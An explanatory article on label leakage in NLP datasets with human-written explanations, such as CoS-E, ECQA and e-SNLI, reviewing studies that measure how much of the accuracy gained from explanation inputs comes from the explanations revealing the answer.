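# Label leakage when human explanations are given to models as input

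## What does it mean to give a model a human explanation as input?

Label leakage occurs when a model's input gives away the answer the model is meant to predict. In some datasets, each example comes with its correct answer and a sentence or two in which a person explains why that answer is correct. A researcher can give a model this explanation along with the example, and accuracy often rises a good deal. But the person who wrote the explanation knew the answer and may have included it in the text, so the model may simply be picking the answer out of the explanation.

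### Inputs, labels and explanations

The setting is supervised classification, in which a model learns from labeled examples to choose a label y for an input x from a set of options. Each example's gold label is the option that the dataset treats as correct. For instance, CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset about everyday situations, contains the question "What are you waiting alongside with when you're in a reception area?" The options are motel, chair, hospital, people and hotels. The input x is the question with its five options, and y is "people".

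An explanation e is free text that a person wrote to say why x has the label y. Many papers call it a rationale. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) print two explanations for the reception question, one from the CoS-E collection and one from ECQA. The CoS-E explanation is "People waiting alongside with when you're in a reception area". The ECQA explanation is longer. It first states that people wait in a reception area, then adds that you can't wait along with a motel, a hotel, a chair or a hospital.

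A dataset with explanations is a set of triples (x, y, e). Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, use this notation and define e as whatever a person answers to "Why does data point x have label y?" They allow e to be missing for some or even most examples, which matters for the smaller collections.

In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets and found three formats of human explanation: free text, highlights, and structured explanations such as chains of facts. A highlight consists of words in the input that a person marked as the reason for the label, so it can only repeat text the model already receives. Free text can add facts from outside the input, which is why researchers prefer it for tasks that need reasoning, but it can also simply state the label.

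Most of the experiments start from a pretrained model such as BERT, RoBERTa or T5, which has learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of such a model on examples of one task. For each training example, the model predicts a label, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the gold label more probable. Researchers then measure accuracy, the share of predictions that match the gold label, on examples held out from training. Random guessing yields 20% on questions with five options and 50% on questions with two.

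The relevant comparison is with a baseline, the same model trained and tested without explanations. A gain in accuracy over this baseline can be stated in percentage points or as a percentage of the baseline's accuracy. If accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, the gain is 10 percentage points, or 20% in relative terms. Sun and colleagues state their main gains in relative terms, which always gives the larger number.

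### Targets, inputs and priors

Explanations can enter the training of a model at three places, and Hase and Bansal locate them with a standard formula. Write X and Y for all the inputs and labels in the training set and θ for the parameters of the model. Training looks for the θ that is most probable given the data, where

p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) · p(θ).

An explanation used as a target becomes part of Y, so the model has to produce it as output. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, trained a network to predict a label and then write an explanation for it, with one weight balancing the two tasks. An explanation used as a prior affects p(θ), the preference for some parameters over others. Hase and Bansal classify as a prior the method in *Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2019), which converts explanations into logical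 rules and uses the rules to label more sentences for training. An explanation used as an input becomes part of X, so the model estimates p(y | x, e) instead of the baseline's p(y | x). With targets and priors of this kind, the model still receives only x at test time, so it can't get the answer to a test question from an explanation, but an explanation given as input could reveal it.

In practice, giving a model an explanation as input mostly means joining its text to the question and answer options. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, gave BERT one sequence per answer option, containing the question, the explanation and that option, with separators in between. BERT scored each sequence, and the option with the highest score was the prediction. The reception question would need five sequences, all with the same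 explanation in the middle. Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, instead joined the question, the numbered choices, a separator, the word "because" and the explanation into a single text. Their models, T5 and BART, wrote out the chosen answer.

### How people write the explanations

For CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), Rajani and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and had one worker explain each question. The worker saw the question, its answer choices and the correct choice, and had to answer "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" by highlighting the relevant words in the question and then writing a short explanation. Software in the browser rejected explanations that had fewer than four words or just copied part of the question or a choice. The researchers later threw out formulaic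 explanations, such as the claim that an answer was the only obvious option, and had workers write new ones.

CoS-E has two versions because CommonsenseQA does. Version 1.0 has three choices per question and version 1.11 has five, so accuracies on the two are not comparable. A typical question from version 1.0 is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The test questions have no explanations, so Sun and colleagues report their CoS-E results on the validation set, a held-out portion that researchers normally use to choose between models.

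*Explanations for CommonsenseQA* (Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues, 2021) introduced ECQA, a set of new explanations for the five-choice questions, written by annotators at a private firm. These annotators also saw the correct answer, but had more to write. They listed facts that support the correct choice, listed facts that rule out each wrong one, and then turned both lists into a paragraph. For the question about where a frisbee in play is likely to be, the CoS-E explanation is "A frisbee floats on air." The ECQA paragraph describes what a frisbee is and what it is for, concludes that in play it will most likely be in the air, and then rules out the park, the roof and the tree. ECQA explanations average about 50 words and CoS-E explanations about 7.

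The largest collection is e-SNLI, which covers natural language inference. In this task the model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In one example, the premise describes an adult in black holding a stick, the hypothesis describes an adult walking away empty-handed, and the gold label is contradiction. The explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Camburu and colleagues showed the workers both sentences and the label. They asked them to highlight the essential words, use at least half of those words in the explanation, and write explanations that make sense without the two sentences. They collected one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair.

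Tafjord, Gardner and colleagues (2019) built QuaRTz in the opposite order. They first picked 400 sentences that state a general relationship, such as "More rain causes damper surfaces." Workers then wrote two-choice questions that the sentence helps to answer, such as whether more rain causes wetter or drier land. Other workers flipped each question, here by changing "more rain" to "less rain," so that the answer switched. The same sentence therefore accompanies questions with opposite answers. Strictly speaking, the sentence is background knowledge, a fact that helps to work out the answer but is not stated in the input, and nobody wrote it to justify a label. Sun and colleagues still use these sentences as e because they don't contain the answer.

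Relation extraction means naming the relation between two marked items in a sentence. For example, given "Steve Jobs founded Apple Inc", a model should identify Jobs as the founder of Apple. Wang and colleagues collected explanations for small samples of two datasets, TACRED and SemEval. Workers supplied both a label and a reason for it. They saw a list of suggested building blocks for the reasons, so the explanations resemble rules. One TACRED sentence says that the subject's husband, the object, died in 1995. The label is "spouse", and the explanation is that the words "s husband" appear between the two items and the items are close together.

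The sizes vary enormously. The figures below combine the counts of Yao and colleagues, Aggarwal and colleagues, Tafjord and colleagues, and Hase and Bansal.

| Dataset | Task | Labels to choose from | Examples with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Natural language inference | 3 | 549,367 training, 9,842 validation, 9,824 test |
| CoS-E v1.0 | Commonsense questions | 3 | 7,610 training, 950 validation |
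| CoS-E v1.11 | Commonsense questions | 5 | 9,741 training, 1,221 validation |
| ECQA | Commonsense questions | 5 | 10,962 |
| QuaRTz | Questions about qualitative relationships | 2 | 3,864, sharing 400 sentences |
| SemEval | Relation extraction | 19 | 203, against 7,016 training examples |
| TACRED | Relation extraction | 42 | 169, against 68,124 training examples |

(Wang and colleagues themselves count 170 explanations for TACRED.) In the two relation datasets, then, almost every example has no explanation of its own, and a model can only use explanations written for other sentences.

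### What the model gets in training and at test

"Training with explanations" can describe several different experiments. In the simplest, the model gets the explanation written for each example, both in training and at test. With the reception question at test time, it also gets the sentence about people waiting, written by a worker who knew that the answer was "people". Sun and colleagues vary this by attaching explanations to only 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the training examples. Yao and colleagues also try a model that was fine-tuned without explanations but gets them at test.

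A stricter experiment supplies each question's human explanation only during training. At test time, the model receives only the reception question and its five options. Rajani and colleagues ran this version too. It matches real use, where new questions arrive without explanations, but the model then has to handle inputs that differ from the ones it trained on.

A machine can also write the missing text. Rajani and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on CoS-E to write an explanation from the question and the choices alone, and passed its output to the classifier in training and at test. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this the reasoning mode and contrast it with a rationalizing mode, in which the model writing the explanation also gets a label to justify. Since the gold label is unknown at test, their rationalizing system writes one explanation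 in support of each option, including the motel, and a classifier chooses among the options with their explanations attached.

In the last arrangement, the system retrieves an explanation that a person wrote for a training example and uses it for a new example. For the reception question, it might retrieve an explanation about a dentist's waiting room. Hase and Bansal exclude an example's own explanation from retrieval during both training and testing, so that the model doesn't learn to rely on information it won't have later.

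Prompting a large language model allows similar choices without fine-tuning. The prompt contains a few solved examples with explanations, followed by a new question without one. Hase and Bansal (2022), in the workshop version of *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, added this arrangement to their list of ways to use explanations as inputs. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares human-written and machine-written explanations in prompts, and swaps explanations between examples so that they no longer fit.

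### Label leakage

An input leaks the label when it reveals the gold label in a way that lets a model skip the task. Inputs other than explanations can also leak the label. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes the problem in legal data, where a model has to predict which statute applies to a case, but some case descriptions already mention the statute by number. A model can copy the number without learning anything about the law, which makes its accuracy misleading. The remedy was to mask every number in the text.

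Explanations are harder to clean up, because their writers were asked to justify the label. The CoS-E explanation of the reception question opens with "people", one of the five options, and contains none of the other four. A model could find the answer by matching words, even with the question deleted. Hase and colleagues give a definition that a program can check, under which an explanation leaks if a second model can predict the label from the explanation alone. They apply it to the outputs of models, where the label is whatever the model predicted. The same procedure applied to human explanations and gold labels is an explanation-only test. The term "leakage" has kept this sense, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses it for explanations that only name the predicted class.

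Hase and colleagues say explicitly that an explanation that leaks the label is not necessarily bad, and Sun and colleagues agree that explanations for human readers naturally lead straight to the answer. A leaking explanation can also provide background knowledge, since one sentence can both name the answer and contain a fact that supports it. Leakage becomes a problem when a researcher wants to know why accuracy went up.

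Hase and Bansal warn that in this situation the benefit of human labelling can be mistaken for an improvement in the model. Suppose a model does better on the reception question when it is given the CoS-E explanation. The worker who wrote that explanation had first been told the answer. Getting the same help on a new question would require a person who already knew its answer, which would leave the model nothing to predict. Rajani and colleagues had noticed this problem in their own experiment with explanations at test time. They called the setting unfair for the same reason and presented its result only as an upper bound on what explanations might contribute.

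Hase and Bansal do consider it reasonable to collect explanations at prediction time in systems that already require a user's attention, such as a program that outlines objects in a photograph while its user corrects it in words. Doing so may not be feasible for a system that is supposed to run unattended.

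## How does an explanation give the answer away?

### The label comes first

In most of these datasets, the label had been chosen before anyone wrote an explanation. The workers who wrote explanations for CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI could all see the label. The explanation e therefore depends on the label y as well as the input x. If the label had been different, the worker would have written a different explanation for the same input. A model that receives e can then use any information about y that remains in the wording.

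*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) calls an explanation "ecologically valid" if its writer also chose the label. Many datasets don't meet this standard because their workers explained a "ground truth" label from earlier work. Having the same person choose and explain the label wouldn't stop leakage, since that person would also have an answer in mind while writing. But workers who explain someone else's label can also pass on an answer they could not have worked out themselves. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that an annotator who is unsure about the label may write a hypothesis at best and a guess at worst. Such an explanation contains little reasoning but can still contain the answer. They suggest asking annotators whether they agree with the label.

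### Naming the answer

The simplest way for an explanation to leak the label is to use the words of the correct option. One CoS-E question asks what people do during their time off from work, and the correct choice is "take trips". The worker who explained the answer wrote that people usually do something relaxing, "such as taking trips". Rajani and colleagues found that 58% of the explanations in CoS-E v1.0 contain the correct answer.

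A search for exact words misses paraphrases. In another question, nobody could understand a drunk man, and the answer is "slurred speech". The explanation, "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking," shares no word with that answer, but it makes the choice easy because the other two options are "lower standards" and "falling down". The hamburger explanation also paraphrases the answer, using "a good time" for "have fun". *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) counts both restating and paraphrasing the label as leakage.

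Some workers wrote explanations that did little more than put the answer into the question. Sun and colleagues give the example "Where can a human find clothes that aren't pants?", which a worker explained with "dress shop can a human find clothes that aren't pants." A model that receives both texts can remove the words they share, leaving only "dress shop". The explanation gives no reason for the answer, but including it in the input reveals as much as including the label.

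Copying from an explanation can also lead to a wrong answer. Hase and colleagues give the example of a question about when people buy more products, where the answer is "economic boom". The human explanation is "being able to use", which is word for word one of the wrong options. Counting the explanations that contain the answer gives only a rough estimate of how many leak it, because the count misses paraphrases and includes explanations that mention the right option along with others.

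### Ruling out the other options

Rajani and colleagues noticed that many CoS-E explanations contain a wrong option, and found workers explaining by elimination in these examples. With three options, an explanation that rules out two of them reveals the answer even if it never mentions the third.

ECQA had annotators rule out the wrong options as part of their explanations. One of its questions asks in what island country ferrets are popular, and the options are own home, North Carolina, Great Britain, hutch and outdoors. The annotator wrote that Great Britain is an island country where ferrets are popular pets, that North Carolina is a state, that a hutch is a type of cage, and so on. All five options appear in the text, so a search for option names no longer singles one out. But the grammar still gives the answer away, because four of the five options come with a "not". The same sentences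 also contain real knowledge, such as that North Carolina is a state and not a country.

Ruling out the other options can also explain nothing. One ECQA question is about where a teacher doesn't tolerate noise during a test. The annotator placed the test in a classroom, then dismissed all the other options in one sentence, saying that nobody conducts tests in those places.

A model may not need to handle the negations, because it can learn to pick whichever option comes up first. Sun and colleagues found that all ECQA explanations discuss the correct option before the wrong ones, which matches the order in which the annotators had listed their facts. They recommend shuffling the sentences before training, which removes the order cue but leaves the negations in place.

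### Wording that goes with one label

The labels of e-SNLI are entailment, neutral and contradiction. Annotators had little reason to write these words in their explanations, but they revealed the label through the form of their sentences. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) lists typical patterns. For a contradiction, annotators often wrote "One cannot X and Y simultaneously." For a neutral pair they wrote "Just because X, doesn't mean Y", and for entailment "X implies Y."

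In each pattern, X and Y hold the content, and the words around them indicate the label. The 2019 paper relies on this separation. Its method takes "eat" and "sleep" from an explanation such as "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" and puts them into the entailment pattern to get "Eat implies sleep." The content is the same, but the sentence now supports the opposite label. The purpose was to find out whether a model that had learned to write explanations from e-SNLI could be led into contradicting itself. The researchers had to discard only 2.6% of the test set, where the explanation contained no negation to delete and matched no pattern on their list.

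Camburu and colleagues had already tried to remove formulaic explanations from e-SNLI. They drew up a list of templates, mostly sorted by label, such as the whole premise followed by "implies" and the whole hypothesis. They then looked for explanations within ten single-character edits of a template, about 11% of the collection, and had workers rewrite them. They were targeting explanations that copied the input without adding anything. An explanation that used the same pattern with a few well-chosen words passed the filter, and Wiegreffe and Marasović report that 28 label-specific templates still dominated afterwards. Camburu and colleagues regard these templates as a natural consequence of the task, which seems right, since there are only so many ways to write that one thing follows from another.

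A single word predicts the label less reliably than a whole pattern. "Implies" usually goes with entailment, but it also appears in the explanation about the adult holding a stick, where the label is contradiction. A classifier has to use the rest of the sentence too, which a neural network can easily do.

Camburu and colleagues tested how much the explanations reveal by training a network to predict the label from the explanation alone, without the premise or the hypothesis. It was right on 96.83% of the test set. Guessing would yield about 33%. The more telling comparison is with a network of similar design that received the two sentences and no explanation, which averaged 84.01%. The explanation by itself was thus a better guide to the label than the sentences that the label describes. (The sentences have a leak of their own. Camburu and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a network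 that saw only the hypothesis reached 67%.)

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, repeated the explanation-only test with T5 and got 97.67% accuracy. This is partly because annotators were told to write explanations that make sense on their own, and a self-contained argument for a label nearly always shows which label it supports.

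### Highlights

A highlight can reveal the label even though it only repeats words already in the model's input, because the annotator chose those words with the label in mind.

In e-SNLI, the rules for highlighting depended on the label. For entailment, workers had to mark at least one word in the premise. For contradiction, they had to mark at least one word in each sentence. For neutral pairs, the software let them mark words only in the hypothesis. A highlight with no words from the premise therefore always means neutral, and a highlight with words only from the premise always means entailment. If the highlight has words from both sentences, the label is entailment or contradiction. A program could make these inferences by checking where the marked words are, without using their meaning.

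Wiegreffe and Marasović give a neutral example in which the premise describes a shirtless man wearing white shorts, and the hypothesis is that a man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk. The worker highlighted "man" and "running on the sidewalk" in the hypothesis. These words don't justify the label, because a reader can't tell from them what the premise leaves open. Camburu and colleagues collected the neutral highlights only as a step toward the written explanation. But the position of the highlighted words in the hypothesis gives the label away completely.

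The amount of marked text is another cue to the label. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, compared six datasets. In e-SNLI, workers highlighted close to 40% of the text in entailment pairs and 16% in neutral pairs. The difference is larger in WikiAttack, a set of Wikipedia comments in which annotators marked personal attacks. They marked about 35% of the text in comments with an attack and less than 5% in comments without one, so an empty highlight practically gives away the label "no attack".

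Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, measured what a model can do with such cues. BERT fine-tuned on the full e-SNLI text reached 89.7% accuracy, but only 73.9% when given just the highlighted words. When they fine-tuned BERT on both full and highlighted texts, so that it could get used to the highlights, its accuracy on highlighted text rose to nearly 100%. They attribute this to probable label leakage and mention the label-specific instructions as a known cause.

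The 73.9% figure probably understates how much the highlighted words help, because a model that has never seen texts with most of the words missing may do badly for that reason alone. Carton and colleagues expected the true value to lie between the two results. They then trained models to choose the highlights themselves, using the input without being told the label, and to predict the label from those highlights. On e-SNLI their best version reached 90.1%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over plain BERT that was not statistically significant. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset whose highlights are the sentences needed to answer a question, the best version gained about 3 points. If the near-perfect score on e-SNLI had come from highlights that pick out the important words, a model that learned to imitate them should have gained more.

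### How often explanations leak

Sun and colleagues carried out the most detailed audit of CoS-E. One of them read all 1,221 explanations in the v1.11 validation set and judged whether each one leaks the correct answer and whether it provides background knowledge. These two judgments give four groups, shown below with an example of each.

| Leaks the answer? | Adds background knowledge? | Explanations | Example |
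|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 547 (44.80%) | "discount shop retail shop", for where to find a cheap book (discount store) |
| No | No | 533 (43.65%) | "This word is most relevant", for why a person would like a large house (lots of space) |
| Yes | Yes | 82 (6.72%) | "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country", for a Spanish-speaking North American country with great coffee (Mexico) |
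| No | Yes | 59 (4.83%) | "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it", for what would not be true of a basketball with a hole (full of air) |

Adding the rows gives 629 explanations that leak, or 51.5%, and 141 that provide knowledge, or 11.5%. Of the explanations that leak, 87% add nothing else. Even among the few that provide knowledge, more than half also reveal the answer, so very little of CoS-E is suited to showing what knowledge alone can do for a model. (The paper's abstract puts the share without background knowledge at 93%. The counts in the table add up to 88.45%, in line with the paper's introduction, where 12% provide additional information.)

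The large group of explanations that neither leak the answer nor inform is partly filler. The sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" appears 119 times in the validation set and seemed to fit only one question. Wiegreffe and Marasović count it 529 times in CoS-E v1.11 and suspect that a single annotator wrote it each time.

Three co-authors independently sorted 100 of the explanations to check the judgments. Their agreement was 0.84 for leakage and 0.65 for background knowledge, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

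Sun and colleagues also asked paid workers to compare CoS-E and ECQA explanations for the same 120 questions. By majority vote among three workers, 43.3% of the CoS-E explanations and 83.3% of the ECQA ones leaked the answer. The workers found background knowledge in 30.0% of the CoS-E explanations and 85.8% of the ECQA ones. Agreement was much lower here, between 0.26 and 0.43, and the 30.0% is well above what Sun and colleagues found in their own reading. But the difference between the two collections is too large to be an artifact of these ratings.

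Ratings of leakage are opinions, but Sun and colleagues also tested whether workers could pick the right answer without seeing the question. For each of 100 questions, the workers saw the explanation and the five options, and either picked an answer or chose "cannot tell". The majority picked the right answer for 43% of the CoS-E explanations and 78% of the ECQA explanations, with an agreement of 0.73. Lucky guesses probably account for little of this, since workers who were unsure could choose "cannot tell".

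ECQA therefore leaks more than CoS-E, but it also contains far more knowledge. The two are linked because a thorough explanation of why one option is right and four are wrong almost inevitably reveals the answer. Another of their studies shows that many CoS-E explanations contain little besides the answer. The researchers wrote empty explanations by turning each question into a statement with the answer filled in, then asked workers which version they would use to explain the answer to someone without the background knowledge. For CoS-E, workers rejected both versions in 92% of cases and chose the human explanation in 3%. For ECQA, they chose the human explanation in 73%.

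Models extract more information from these texts than people do. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' explanation-only test, T5 received the explanation and the answer options, and it chose correctly on 68.63% of CoS-E v1.11 and 84.84% of v1.0. The first figure comes from the same 1,221 questions that Sun and colleagues sorted by hand. By a rough estimate from their sorting, a model that answered correctly whenever the explanation leaked and guessed among five options on the rest would score about 61%. T5 scored some 7 points higher. It may have used patterns that a reader wouldn't call a leak, or learned that some options are more likely to be correct regardless of the explanation.

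Hase and colleagues count an explanation as leaking if T5 can predict the label from it. By this test, about 85% of CoS-E explanations and 97% of e-SNLI explanations leak. The test also counts lucky guesses as leaks, which matters more when there are few options. Even by the lower human estimates, roughly half of CoS-E explanations leak the label.

### Why the gain in accuracy can't settle the matter

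An artificial example shows why a rise in accuracy doesn't reveal which kind of help a model received. Let x and b be two independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the label be

y = x XOR b,

which is 1 if x and b differ and 0 if they are equal. The model sees x. It doesn't see b, which plays the part of background knowledge. Without b, the value of x is no help at all, because y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever x is. The model can only guess and is right half the time.

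Uncertainty is measurable in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Write H(Y) for the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | E) for what remains of it once the explanation is known. The information that the explanation carries by itself is

I(E; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | E),

and the information it adds for a model that already has the input is

I(E; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, E).

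Now suppose the explanation states the fact b. Someone who reads only "b is 1" learns that y is the opposite of x, but without x, y is as uncertain as before, so the explanation alone carries 0 bits about y. Together with x it determines y, so it adds 1 bit for a model that has x. If the explanation states y instead, it carries 1 bit alone and also adds 1 bit for a model that has x.

| What the explanation states | Information alone | Information added to x | Accuracy from x | Accuracy from x and e | Accuracy from e alone |
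|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact b | 0 bits | 1 bit | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| The answer y | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 100% in both rows. A model given the fact still has to combine b with x, which is the task, while a model given the answer can ignore x. Only the last column distinguishes the two cases, and measuring it requires a test without the input.

e-SNLI contains a close counterpart. Camburu and colleagues point out that "A woman is a person" correctly explains two pairs with different labels. The premise in both is that a woman is in the park. If the hypothesis is that a person is in the park, the label is entailment, and if it is that there is no person in the park, the label is contradiction. The explanation works like b, since it decides the label only in combination with the sentences. But an annotator could also explain the contradiction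 by writing that there cannot be no person in the park if a woman is there. This version rests on the same fact and reveals the label to anyone who reads it. The score of 96.83% suggests that annotators mostly wrote explanations of the revealing kind.

Jiang and colleagues measured the added information with T5 on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that come with relevant facts. The facts alone scored 0.121. A sentence that only stated the answer scored 0.673, more than five times as high, and adding the facts to that sentence did not raise the score. The researchers propose dividing an explanation into a leaking part and a remainder, and counting only what the remainder adds to x. They concede that in ordinary language the two parts are usually too entangled to separate completely.

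A legitimate fact can also predict the answer by itself. Suppose that in the coin example x is 1 three quarters of the time. A model that sees only b can assume that x is 1 and get y right 75% of the time. The explanation alone then carries about 0.19 bits of information about y, even though it still states only b. QuaRTz partly avoids this because its flipped questions pair the same sentence with both answers, but most datasets aren't balanced in this way.

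Sun and colleagues put the explanation for the basketball question, that air cannot stay in an object with a hole, among the few that inform without leaking. Yet "full of air" is the only one of the five options that mentions air, so a model could choose it without seeing the question. An explanation-only test would then count the explanation as a leak, even though it contains the fact needed to answer the question.

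## How much of the accuracy gain is leakage?

### Accuracy without the question

Rajani and colleagues published the first accuracies with CoS-E explanations when they released the dataset. On the 950 validation questions of v1.0, BERT scored 63.8% without explanations and 89.8%, an upper bound, with each question's own explanation in both training and validation. They also trained BERT on several reduced inputs, and those results give a first idea of where the 26-point gain comes from.

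| What BERT received besides the answer options | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only (plain baseline) | 63.8% |
| Question and own explanation | 89.8% |
| Own explanation, no question | 84.5% |
| Question and highlighted words | 70.0% |
| Highlighted words, no question | 53.0% |
| Question and own explanation, using only explanations that share no word with any option | 67.6% |

BERT did far better with the explanation alone than with the question alone. Removing the question from the input lowered its accuracy by only 5.3 points, which left it 20.7 points above the baseline. A model can therefore get about 80% of the gain without combining the explanation with the question. This isn't an exact measure of leakage, because a fact can point to one option without stating it, as with the basketball that is no longer "full of air".

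People did much worse than BERT at the same task. Workers who saw only the CoS-E explanation and the options picked the right answer about 52% of the time. BERT had the advantage of training on 7,610 explanations with their answers.

Highlighting words in the question raised accuracy 6.2 points above the baseline. Rajani and colleagues conclude that written explanations provide much more information than a pointer to the important words. That is certainly true, but the extra information could include the answer itself.

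The last row of the table comes closest to a control for leakage. Only 23% of the explanations share no word with any option, and BERT still gained 3.8 points with these. Rajani and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations are useful beyond mentioning an option. It is hard to tell how strong this evidence is, because they don't specify which questions BERT answered. If it answered only the 23% that have such an explanation, about 220 questions, the accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points and the gain could easily be chance. If it answered all 950, most of them without an explanation, the whole gain would have to come from those 220, where it would be about 17 points.

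In either case, the filter lets paraphrases through, such as the explanation of the drunk man's slurred speech.

Rajani and colleagues also rewrote the explanations for 50 random questions to make them misleading. Accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, well below the 50% they give for the baseline. They see this as evidence that informative explanations are valuable. One would also expect this drop from a model that has learned to take its answer from the explanation.

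Wiegreffe and colleagues made a similar comparison with T5, training separate models on the input, on the explanation, and on both.

| Dataset | Input only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.95% | 97.67% | 98.72% |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 69.16% | 84.84% | 90.42% |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 61.75% | 68.63% | 80.84% |

On CoS-E v1.0, T5 came within a point of BERT's results both with and without the question. On e-SNLI, the explanation alone is enough for 6.7 of the 7.8 points gained. On CoS-E v1.11, it is enough for only 6.9 of the 19.1 points, and adding the question provides the other 12.2. Wiegreffe and colleagues use this to argue that explanations often don't contain enough information to determine the answer.

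A model could gain those 12.2 points without combining the explanation with the question, as someone using background knowledge would. It could just copy the answer where the explanation contains it and ignore the explanation where it doesn't. In the audit by Sun and colleagues, 43.65% of the v1.11 explanations neither leaked the answer nor added knowledge. On these, a model without the question can only guess, which would yield about 20% accuracy. Their T5, trained on all the CoS-E explanations, still got 58% of these questions right, presumably by answering them from the question. That difference of 38 points on 43.65% of the questions comes to more than 16 points overall.

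### The TREU score

Yao and colleagues compared accuracy with and without explanations on five datasets: both versions of CoS-E, ECQA, e-SNLI and ComVE, which asks which of two sentences goes against common sense. They object to treating every human explanation as a gold standard and propose to judge explanations by how much they help a model. Their score, TREU, combines three accuracies:

- A₀ is the accuracy of the plain baseline, trained and tested without explanations.
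- A₁ is the accuracy of a model trained and tested with explanations.
- A₂ is the accuracy of the plain baseline when it receives explanations only at test time.

The score adds two differences:

TREU = (A₁ − A₀) + (A₂ − A₀).

It can range from −2 to 2. The first difference is the gain for a model that has learned to use explanations, and the second is the gain for a model that hasn't. Yao and colleagues call the second difference the simulatability score and present the first as their addition to it. But Wiegreffe and colleagues compute a version of simulatability with a model trained on explanations, which amounts to the first difference.

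The table gives the results for T5. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of the baseline's errors that disappear when the model gets explanations in both training and testing.

| Dataset | A₀ | A₁ | A₂ | TREU | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 57.2% | 98.9% | 74.6% | 0.591 | 97% |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 60.8% | 80.3% | 61.0% | 0.197 | 50% |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 69.5% | 87.8% | 64.5% | 0.133 | 60% |
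| e-SNLI | 90.7% | 98.1% | 67.6% | −0.157 | 80% |
| ComVE | 88.0% | 94.9% | 52.7% | −0.284 | 58% |

Accuracy rose on every dataset when the model had explanations in both training and test. BART also improved on every dataset, going from 42.8% to 90.1% on ECQA and from 51.2% to 79.0% on CoS-E v1.0. TREU ranked the five datasets in the same order for both models, while the second difference alone ordered e-SNLI and ComVE differently for BART. Yao and colleagues consider this consistency an advantage of their score. They conclude from the gains that human explanations help models even when people rate them poorly, and that the CoS-E explanations are "indeed helpful".

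The gains don't support the conclusion that explanations help, if helping means more than giving the answer. Hase and colleagues described two reasons why a model may do well with a poor explanation. The model could have answered from the input alone, or the explanation may restate the answer. TREU corrects for the first by subtracting A₀, but it doesn't correct for the second. Suppose someone replaced the explanation of the reception question with "The answer is people" and did the same for every other question. A trained model would soon get everything right, so A₁ − A₀ would be as large as it can be. A pretrained model might also follow these statements without any training on explanations, which would raise A₂. Explanations that contain no reasons could therefore get the highest possible score.

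In the coin example, where the label is x XOR b, TREU may even favor leakage. Stating the fact b and stating the answer y both raise A₁ to 100%, so the first difference is the same. But a model trained only on x has never learned to combine x with b, so receiving b may not improve its accuracy. It is more likely to improve with y, which it only needs to copy. The consistent ranking across T5 and BART doesn't rule this out, because both models can copy.

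Jiang and colleagues tested earlier scores for explanations, including those that Hase and colleagues and Wiegreffe and colleagues used. They found that these scores were highly sensitive to explanations that simply restate the label or paraphrase the question and label together. Such explanations got inflated scores compared with human-written ones.

Another experiment by Yao and colleagues makes copying look likely. They trained T5 on random portions of the training data, from 10% to the full set. With explanations, T5 reached 98.1% accuracy on ECQA after training on 10% of the data, about 760 questions, and 98.8% after training on all of it. Without explanations, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 56.6% over the same range. On CoS-E v1.0, accuracy with explanations rose from 87.3% to 90.2%. Yao and colleagues infer that fine-tuning doesn't teach the model new knowledge from the explanations.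 A few hundred examples seem to be enough for it to learn that the answer is in the text after "because".

TREU isn't a good measure of leakage either. The e-SNLI explanations almost always reveal the label, yet their score is negative because the plain baseline's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 67.6% when it received them. The drop was concentrated in neutral pairs, where accuracy fell by more than 40 points. Yao and colleagues suspect that negation in the explanations confused the models, and note that the problem went away once the models trained with explanations. Phrases such as "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" reveal the label only to a model that has learned which label they go with. The score also depends on the dataset's difficulty. T5 got only 9.3% of e-SNLI wrong to begin with, so explanations couldn't add more than 9.3 points there, though they removed a larger share of its errors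 than on either version of CoS-E.

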